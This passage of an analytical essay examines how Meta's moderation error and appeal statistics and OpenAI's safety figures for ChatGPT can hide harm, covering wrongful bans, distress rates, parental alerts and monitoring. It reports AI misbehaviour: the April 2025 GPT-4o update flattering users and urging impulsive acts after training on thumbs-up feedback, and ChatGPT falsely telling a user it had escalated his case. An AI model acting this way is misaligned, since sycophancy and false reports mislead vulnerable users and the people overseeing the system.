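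Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic removals that it later restores, and cautions that not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta also gives rates for Facebook posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which range from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, so every language has a higher rate than the overall one. That is presumably because the total includes a huge number of automatic actions with no language attached, such as spam removals, which users rarely contest.

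The apparent error rate for closed accounts is diluted in the same way. Meta restored 0.8% of the 108.7 million accounts it closed, but it had closed 106.3 million of them for "account integrity", a category that probably consists mostly of fake accounts, and another 320,000 for fraud. Users complained about 40% of the remaining 2.1 million closures, and Meta restored about one account in eight.

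### People who do not or cannot appeal

Many users who lose a post or an account won't know that they can appeal, or won't think a deleted comment is worth the trouble. Some appeals depend on outside help. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body based in Dublin, received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) attributes the record month partly to organisations that submit disputes for their members or causes. Between those months, the centre also started accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts. The increase therefore doesn't show that bad decisions rose ninefold.

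Other users want to appeal but run into obstacles. Weatherbed reported in The Verge that the European Commission had preliminarily found that Meta makes it confusing to challenge moderation decisions and that its interfaces appear to use deceptive designs. Meta doesn't allow appeals where it sees "extreme safety concerns". Platforms can also suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, nearly all at YouTube. Most of those complaints may have been baseless, but a suspended user may have trouble getting anyone to look at a real mistake later.

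Users outside the EU have no right to take a dispute to an out-of-court body. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes how Jasmine Ault in Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Within minutes of pressing the appeal button, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account didn't follow its rules. She could reach only chatbots, which couldn't help her. Appeal statistics would count her case as a correctly rejected complaint.

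### Reversals won by default

An out-of-court body might give a better estimate of the error rate than a platform because it isn't reviewing its own decisions, but its overall figures can include cases decided by default. Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and 88% went against the platform. In 7,378 cases, the centre decided for the user because the platform never sent the disputed content. These default decisions don't show whether the original removal was right.

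The centre examined the content in 2,907 cases and overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions, or 59%. Even this figure combines wrongful removals with failures to remove harmful content, because people can complain about either.

| Complaint | Cases decided after reviewing the content | Overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform left harmful content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's content | nearly 600 | 52% |
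| Platform suspended the user's account | under 150 | 35% |

The relevant figures for wrongful removals are 52% and 35%, but the second is less reliable. The centre reviewed fewer than 3 in 100 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes it had received about suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes claimed that they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension, and sometimes sent only the short description from the user's profile. We don't know whether they were more likely to find the evidence for clear-cut violations, but if they were, 35% is too low for the whole group.

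User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, reports a similar gap. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed proceedings, but in only 72.1% of those whose substance it could assess. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed. These numbers come from Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights and have an interest in the success of such bodies.

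Maynard's total for all out-of-court bodies shows that 85.5% of 7,770 decisions went against the platforms in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't separate out the defaults. The European Commission gives 52% for the first half of the year. A change in the share of defaults could account for the whole difference, so these two figures don't show that moderation got worse.

Both totals also cover very few people. Maynard found about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. People who take a dispute that far are probably unusually persistent or sure of their case, so even a perfect review of every dispute would not give the error rate for ordinary users.

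Winning may not help the user much either. According to User Rights' figures, complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta's platforms. A user can win a default decision against Meta and be counted as a success in the statistics without getting their account back.

### Meta's error rate and its change of policy

Meta does look at removals that nobody has appealed. It says it regularly audits random samples of the decisions its algorithms and reviewers make, which is the kind of check needed in the invented example. For years it published no error rate from these audits, but that changed in January 2025, when it announced it would remove less content.

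According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. To reduce such mistakes, it decided to keep searching proactively for illegal and high-severity content but to rely more on user reports for lesser violations. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing content and, in some cases, added more layers of review.

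Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that, worldwide, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. For the first half of 2026, Meta reported about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

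The error rate looks very different when measured against all content than when measured against removals alone. Meta stressed that less than 0.1% of all content produced in the third quarter of 2025 was removed by mistake. In the same report, Meta said that about one removal in ten was wrong. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* counts at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in those three months, which is more than 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

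Particle.news also reports that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide since January. The share of removals that were mistakes fell much less, from between 10% and 20% to roughly 10%. If Meta measured both on the same basis, most of the improvement must have come from removing far less content and a smaller part from judging it better, though both changes help people who would otherwise have wrongly lost a post.

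If the change left more harmful content up, prevalence should have risen, and to some extent it did. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged, while Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* led with the increases, and the data fit both descriptions.

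Later figures are harder to interpret. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook was 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, 0.15–0.16% in the fourth and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the policy change. But Meta says that new training for reviewers in 2025 changed how they label samples, and it attributes the 2026 increase to world events. Nobody can tell how much of the tripling came from the policy change without a set of old samples labelled by the new standard.

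The precision figure can also hide a short, severe failure. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the rate of mistakes "remained consistent" in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for "a very brief period". Meta doesn't say how long that was. If it was three days, and the previous quarter's 570,000 wrong removals a day were normal, the bug would have added about 1.7 million mistakes and raised the quarter's total by about 3%.

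Finally, Meta calculates precision per piece of content, so a deleted joke and a deleted photo that leads to a false accusation of a crime each count as one mistake. The published figure does not show how many people wrongly lost an entire account.

### People wrongly accused of child exploitation

After the 2025 change, Meta kept searching for the most serious violations and was stepping up its work against child exploitation. According to BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*, Meta's Korean office told Minhee Choi, a member of South Korea's parliament, that the company was cracking down globally on child and youth pornography. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children.

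Over the same months, people in many countries complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* tells several of their stories. A 21-year-old woman in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Meta never told her which post was at fault, so she could only guess that it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. She hopes to work as a lawyer in juvenile justice, where an accusation like this could ruin her career.

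Ryan (also not his real name), a former teacher in London, lost his Instagram account in May and spent a month appealing. In June, the BBC understands, a human moderator reviewed the case again and concluded that he had broken the rule. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told him by email that it had made a mistake. He summed up the message as "Sorry we called you a paedophile for two months". Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time on Facebook as well. He got Facebook back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published its story. He felt isolated and feared that the police would come to his door.

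The fear was plausible. In the third quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. But none of the people in the BBC's story describes a visit from the police.

Bans under other rules also did serious damage. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost clients along with an Instagram profile that she had built up over five years and that had more than 5,000 followers. Meta banned Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, under its cybersecurity rules. For 12 days he was cut off from private Facebook groups where patients exchange advice about treatment. Under the same rules, Meta restored 94 posts in the EU for every 100 complaints.

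The cases came to light mainly because people went to journalists. An earlier BBC story, republished by RTC89FM, describes three people whose accounts Meta had permanently closed but restored shortly after reporters asked about them. By then more than 100 others had contacted the BBC, and the number later passed 500. Lucia's account was restored about seven hours after the BBC mentioned it to Meta's press office. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Natalia, a children's intensive care nurse in California, was banned in July over the same accusation and turned to a local television station because she was desperate.

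Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but it denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It repeatedly declined to comment on individual cases, though it often reversed the bans, and it has not explained what went wrong. Users blame AI for both the bans and the rejected appeals, which is plausible given how much of the process Meta has automated. But Ryan's case suggests that human reviewers can also get these decisions wrong.

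Nobody outside Meta knows how many people this happened to. More than 36,000 people signed a petition accusing the company of false bans, but some may not have been banned themselves, and others may have deserved their bans. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), puts the number in the thousands. Either number would be a tiny share of Meta's users. If a classifier screened 3 billion users and correctly cleared 99.999% of the innocent ones, it would still accuse about 30,000 innocent people of a terrible crime.

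Meta's monitoring could in principle have caught this. After Meta launches an automated tool, it tracks how many users appeal and how often they succeed, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. But this only works if appeals are decided correctly. When a reviewer wrongly confirms a ban, as happened to Ryan, the failed appeal counts as evidence that the tool works. The EU figures did show a warning sign: Facebook restored 46 posts for every 100 complaints about removals under the child exploitation rule. Meta publishes no such figure for accounts banned under that rule.

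Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews platform decisions independently, doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so someone banned on that accusation probably couldn't have taken the case there. The exclusion is understandable, because few organisations can lawfully handle such images, but it leaves people facing such a serious accusation with fewer places to contest it.

Meta also has good reason to be cautious. Leaving an abuser's account open can lead to lasting harm to a child, and a company that required certainty before every ban would leave many such accounts open. That is a reason to suspend accounts quickly on suspicion, but it doesn't justify withholding the reason from the user or rejecting appeals within minutes. A fast, competent review of suspended accounts wouldn't put children at greater risk if the accounts stayed suspended in the meantime.

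Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, took its first case about a permanently closed account only in 2026. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* reports that the board approved the ban because the account's owner had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. But the board, which received more than 750 public comments, criticised Meta for failing to review the threats quickly. It also called for detailed reasons, the chance to explain an appeal in writing, human review of borderline cases and published data on closed accounts. Meta had escalated the case only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. Lucia, whose account was harmless, had similarly needed a reporter's help to get it reopened.

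Complaints have continued since. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to contest a wrongful ban was often through more AI. Germany's regulator received over 2,000 complaints about online platforms in 2025, most often about accounts and services restricted without a proper explanation, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). In October, Ströbele Romero (2026) described in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* bans that often hit queer and progressive accounts, which critics regard as censorship. The published reversal rates can't show whether the critics are right. Outsiders could test the claim only if Meta let them review a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed.

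## ChatGPT: favourable test results and users in distress

Someone who loses an Instagram account knows at once that something has gone wrong, but a person whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may feel grateful and so never complain. The chatbot's company therefore relies more on its own tests and monitoring. OpenAI has published results from both for ChatGPT, and lawsuits and journalists have made public the records of a few individual users.

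### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tried separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

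The update did well on OpenAI's existing tests. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to people asking about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track overall progress. A model that agreed too readily with a well-meaning user could pass all of these checks.

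The A/B test was an especially weak check because OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of feedback it used to judge the result. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to get them whether or not its advice is good. Ten times as many test users would have made the result more precise without showing whether the advice was good.

The one warning came from the expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, a risk staff had been discussing for a while, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

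The company watched early use and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within three days of launch, so this was not a case of an average hiding harm to 50 people. A test for sycophancy might well have revealed it before launch. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The fault lay partly in a missing metric, and an aggregate review that included a measure of sycophancy could have caught the problem.

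Reading a few conversations would also have taken little time. If, hypothetically, 5% of the new model's replies were plainly sycophantic, a random sample of 59 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. But the reader would still have had to recognise the problem, and OpenAI's experts had spent a long time talking to the model without identifying it as sycophancy.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over qualitative signals even when A/B test results look good, and made problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality grounds for stopping a release.

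That rule will be hard to apply. Suppose ten testers try each new model, and each independently has a 10% chance of finding a good one slightly off. About 65% of good models would draw at least one objection. OpenAI can't learn from one correct warning in April 2025 how often its testers raise false alarms. Their unease is probably more useful as a trigger for investigation, like the mortality ratio at Mid Staffordshire. It could justify spending a few days reading trial conversations and building a test for any problems found there.

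### Counting people and counting messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of serious distress. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, a total ChatGPT had passed by then.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
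| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Possible psychosis or mania affects an estimated seven users in 10,000. The figure in the last column is lower, at one in 10,000, because it is a share of messages rather than users, and a person in the middle of a manic episode may also send messages that show no sign of illness, such as a request for a recipe or help with an email.

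The two columns together give a rough idea of how much each affected person writes about the problem. If a share $u$ of users shows the sign, a share $m$ of messages contains it, and the average user sends $M$ messages a week, then the average affected user sends

$$k = \frac{m}{u}\,M$$

messages that contain the sign. Suppose $M$ is 21, or three messages a day. For psychosis or mania, $k$ is then about 3. (OpenAI rounds its figures, so anything from about 1.5 to 4.5 would fit.) The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure covers only explicit planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With one definition for both, the gap between the two shares would be wider.

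Counting users also misses how often each one mentions suicide. A user who mentions it once in a week and a user who talks about little else each add one to the total, so an operator also needs to know how many users sent one such message, how many sent ten and how many sent a hundred.

A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a longer period. The total for a year would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week. The true number must lie between these, and it affects what kind of help would be useful, because a month-long crisis calls for a different response from a single bad night.

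A constant rate can also hide growth in the number of people affected. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% to 900 million users and gets more than 1.35 million people. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, 1.5 million people are now affected, 300,000 more than in October 2025.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably. Its detection system has to produce some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Applying the correction for a labeller's mistakes to the 0.07% shows how much the estimate could change. If the system wrongly flags 0.03% of unaffected users and catches 80% of affected ones, the true share is 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If it has no false alarms but catches only half of the affected users, the true share is 0.14%,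 or 1.1 million people.

All these numbers describe the state users are in when they write to ChatGPT. As OpenAI points out, distress exists in every society, and a product with this many users will have many who are in distress. The conversation may have helped some of them. Estimating harm would also require knowing how ChatGPT replied and what happened to the person afterwards.

### What the 65–80% reduction measures

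OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, which had since replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, cut poor replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It counted a reply as poor if it didn't fully comply with the company's own detailed guides to good and bad behaviour. OpenAI also ran automated tests on deliberately difficult conversations and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare replies from different models.

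| Area | Estimated cut in live use | Compliance on hard tests, before and after | Cut in poor replies on hard tests | Cut according to clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests in every area. The comparison is imperfect because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns use the August 2025 version of GPT-5. But the automated tests measure compliance with the same guides that OpenAI used to teach the model, so a model could do better on them than with an independent doctor. Two clinicians judging the same reply agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If about half the replies were undesirable, that is a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, close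 to the 0.45 for doctors judging whether a hospital death was avoidable.

OpenAI reported a 65% cut in the rate of poor replies in live use, but not the rate before or after it. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning gets one crucial reply a week. The cut would leave 42,000 poor replies a week if 10% used to fall short, or 4,200 if 1% did. Readers can't tell from the percentage whether either number is close to the truth.

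The 65% figure also gives every poor reply the same weight. A reply that omits a helpline and a reply that encourages someone to die would both fail to comply fully with the guides, so the total could fall that much even if only the milder failures became less common.

Long conversations add to the problem, because a person in crisis may receive hundreds of replies. If mistakes were independent, a model that handled each reply properly 99% of the time would have an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 replies. OpenAI built a separate test of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed reliable in more than 95% of cases. This was progress on a known weakness, but even a small share of over a million people can be tens of thousands.

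### Three people's records

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened.

OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It told PolitiFact that the lawsuit contained selected parts of his chats that needed more context, and that it had given the full transcripts to the court under seal. In a court filing, it said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer said it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability and that ChatGPT had encouraged him on the night he died.

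Both counts could be correct. A test that grades replies one at a time would score a hundred referrals as a hundred good replies. If 50 replies in a history of 5,000 were dangerous, the compliance rate would still be 99%. Judging how the conversations affected him requires reading them in order, including what came after each referral, which the seal prevents outsiders from doing.

If the allegation about the flags is accurate, detection was not the main problem. The hypothetical classifier described earlier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations. At that rate per message, a harmless user would have to send about 75,000 messages to collect 377 flags. Even if false alarms cluster, ranking accounts by their number of flags would have put this account high on the list for human review.

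Allan Brooks survived nearly a month in 2025 during which ChatGPT convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later obtained the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain more than a million words, which would take one person about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

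In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He ran the tools on the transcripts afterwards. The results show that OpenAI could have detected the pattern without anyone spending 67 hours on it, but they don't prove that the company had the flags at the time.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation internally and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. A user who believed this would not have reported the problem elsewhere, so his complaint would not have appeared in any count of complaints.

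Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist had not known how ill she was. Months later, her friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended the American crisis line to her, though nobody knows whether she called it. Her parents chose not to sue. If her friend had not looked at the laptop, neither OpenAI nor a regulator would have had a complaint to review.

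These three histories came to light because of a lawsuit, a newspaper's interest and a friend's curiosity, so they don't show how common such cases are. It is also very difficult to tell from a transcript whether a person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

### Warnings inside the company

OpenAI had some reason to look for such cases earlier. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a study of heavy users, done with OpenAI, that published troubling results in March 2025. That month, users were also emailing OpenAI executives about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. The company employed investigators to look for abuse of its products, but they reportedly were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

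The study had also led to a modest proposal to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions. Safety researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and nothing came of the idea until reports of severe effects on users appeared months later.

The colleagues' criticism may have been fair, but it would have mattered more for a costly or risky change. A reminder to take a break is easy to withdraw if it doesn't help, so weak evidence was enough to justify a trial. The emails also supported a trial. They were too few to establish a rate, but so were the six reports of blood clots that led American regulators to search for more cases.

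### Teenagers' average use and their parents' alerts

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* promises stronger protections and more parental controls, and says the company automatically places users in this version if they give their age as under 18 or its system estimates that they are. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a high-risk situation. Two very different accounts of how teenagers were faring came out on 7 October.

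In OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% were in conversation for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

The average is compatible with very heavy use by a few teenagers. If 98% of teenage users spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. The share of heavy users is more useful to know than the average, and in this example it would be 20,000 people for every million users. Time is also a poor measure of danger, since one teenager can ask for help in a crisis in five minutes and another can spend three hours on a school project.

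OpenAI also reported that nearly half of users paused or left within five minutes in conversations where a break reminder appeared, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story. The company took this as a sign that the reminders work, but some people who have been chatting for a long time would have stopped that soon anyway. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a randomly chosen group. Even then, the teenagers most in need of a break may be among those who carry on.

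The other report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each one to a parent's account. In conversations of up to an hour, they openly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. OpenAI's stated target is to alert parents within an hour, but no alert arrived for any of the accounts.

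Alerts did arrive for two other accounts, on which testers had discussed such topics for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, the other produced two, both within an hour of testing on the topic. Those last two alerts came faster than the ones in November 2025, when Common Sense Media waited from 24 to more than 48 hours and sometimes never got an alert, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

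The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time would have little protection.

OpenAI disputes the tests, saying that parents can't receive alerts until about three hours after they link the accounts and that most of the tests may have been over by then. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its conclusion.

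How much the tests prove depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If 12 valid accounts produced no alerts, the true chance of an alert in such a conversation is probably no higher than 22%, using the same 5% criterion as the rule of three. If only four were valid, it could be as high as 53%. Either would be a poor result for a feature that parents may rely on, but the second is consistent with a system that works about half the time.

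The evidence that alerts depend on an account's history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked to a parent for longer and were on paid plans, while all the new accounts were free. Any of these differences could explain the result. To separate these explanations, testers could take accounts with months of ordinary homework questions, link them to a parent, wait a day and then disclose a crisis once.

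OpenAI's defence also concedes to its critics that parents get no alerts for the first three hours after linking their account to their child's. OpenAI mentioned this wait on its help page only after the institute had shown it a draft of the findings.

The institute's testers registered several accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but over many days of testing it never moved the accounts to the teenage version. Teenagers who did the same would get no parental alerts, and OpenAI's averages for teenage users would leave them out unless it identified their age in some other way.

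The institute receives money from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, although it says it has full control over its findings. It also admits that its comparison of ChatGPT before and after the launch can't separate the effects of the new teenage settings from those of other changes to the model. This limitation weakens its claim that some protections got worse, but doesn't affect its finding about the missing alerts.

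### Detecting a crisis and acting on it

From outside, nobody can tell why an alert failed to arrive. The classifier may have missed the message, or the flag may have waited in a queue, or a reviewer may have decided that it wasn't serious enough. The chance that a person in danger gets help through monitoring is roughly

$$P(\text{help}) = d \times r \times a,$$

where $d$ is the chance that the system flags the conversation, $r$ the chance that someone reviews a flagged conversation in time, and $a$ the chance that the reviewer takes useful action. Suppose these are 80%, 10% and 50%. Then 4% of people in danger get help. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 5%, while doubling the number of cases that reviewers reach in time would raise it to 8%.

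OpenAI seems to have too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up. Reading one five-minute conversation for each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week would take 2,500 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. Most of those people may not need someone at OpenAI to intervene, but the company can't tell which ones do without some way of ranking them.

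OpenAI has treated users who may harm themselves differently from users who may harm others. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help. This response relies on the same model that may be making things worse. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm someone else, it sends the conversation to a small team of people who can ban the account.

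Human review doesn't guarantee action either. In February 2026, a shooting in Canada killed eight people and wounded at least 25. The 18-year-old suspect was found dead at the scene. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that employees had discussed the suspect's conversations months before the attack but didn't contact the police at the time. The article says OpenAI's standard required a "credible and imminent risk" that the user would seriously injure someone. OpenAI approached the police after the attack.

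That decision may have been better than it looks in hindsight. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, a lower threshold would have sent police to the homes of all those people, who posed no danger. The company's choice would be much harder to defend if there were only five.

OpenAI did contact the FBI in another case, which Waldvogel and De Vynck describe in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. A Florida man had allegedly told ChatGPT repeatedly since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. The FBI informed local police in May, and they identified the woman, learned that the man had been sending her anonymous messages, and arrested him. The police could confirm the danger from evidence outside the chat, which OpenAI's reviewers don't have.

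One of the invented teenagers in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests lives with an abusive father, and an immediate self-harm alert to him could put a real child in her position in more danger. A reviewer who reads the conversation could notice the danger when an automatic system might not, but another child may not have time to wait for a review. An operator could send most alerts automatically and hold for review only those where the conversation mentions abuse at home. It would need enough reviewers to read those conversations quickly.

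### The privacy cost of human reading

More reviewers would also mean more strangers reading conversations that users consider private. Many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats against others to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*).

People also read ChatGPT conversations outside safety emergencies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the model less sycophantic. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, and although OpenAI removes usernames and tries to remove personal information, it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the material doubted that users imagine a contractor reading their chats. Anthropic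 told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

This kind of reading intrudes on users' privacy without helping the person in the conversation. Removing usernames protects users from curious readers, but it also means that a contractor who sees a bad reply to a suicidal user can't find out who that user is. The contractor can still mark the reply as bad, which may help future users. An operator could address this by letting a separate, smaller team restore the identity when a reader reports an emergency.

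Fear that a stranger will read their messages could harm users. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, and that a chatbot appeals to them because it is always available, free and doesn't judge. Someone like Rottenberg, who told no one else, might have told no one at all if she had expected a stranger to see her messages. ChatGPT could not then have encouraged her to seek help, and OpenAI's estimates of distress would have been slightly lower.

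OpenAI has said that it plans to encrypt messages so that no one else can read them, not even the company. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, highly vetted team. (The company also uses AI models that read conversations in search of unknown failures.)

The plan would protect most users' privacy, but human reviewers would see only the conversations that automated systems flag. They might never see one like Brooks's, in which nobody threatens anyone and the user is delighted for weeks. Without a random sample of unflagged conversations, they also couldn't estimate how many like it the systems miss.

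OpenAI could ask users for permission to read a random sample of their conversations in full, as Brooks gave Adler permission to read his. Many would refuse, and those with the most painful conversations might be the most likely to refuse. The company could partly check for this by comparing automated distress scores for users who agree and users who refuse, without anyone reading the messages of those who refuse. That comparison would miss any kind of distress the scores don't detect.

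## AI models that read conversations in search of unknown failures

A language model can read private conversations without showing them to a stranger, and far more cheaply than a person can. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) estimates that Anthropic's tool of the same name could summarise and group 100,000 conversations for $48.81. At that price, the operator in the invented example could process all 20 million of its weekly conversations for about $9,800. Having people read them, at five minutes each, would take more than 41,000 full-time staff. Careful reasoning about each conversation would cost more than a short summary, but AI companies can now afford to have models look for failures that nobody thought to test for.

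### Conversations in which the user's mood gets worse

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user is becoming upset, frustrated or discouraged. For each conversation they find, they assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and support their answer with quotations. They score severity from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7. Models then group similar problems and summarise each group so staff can see which problems recur.

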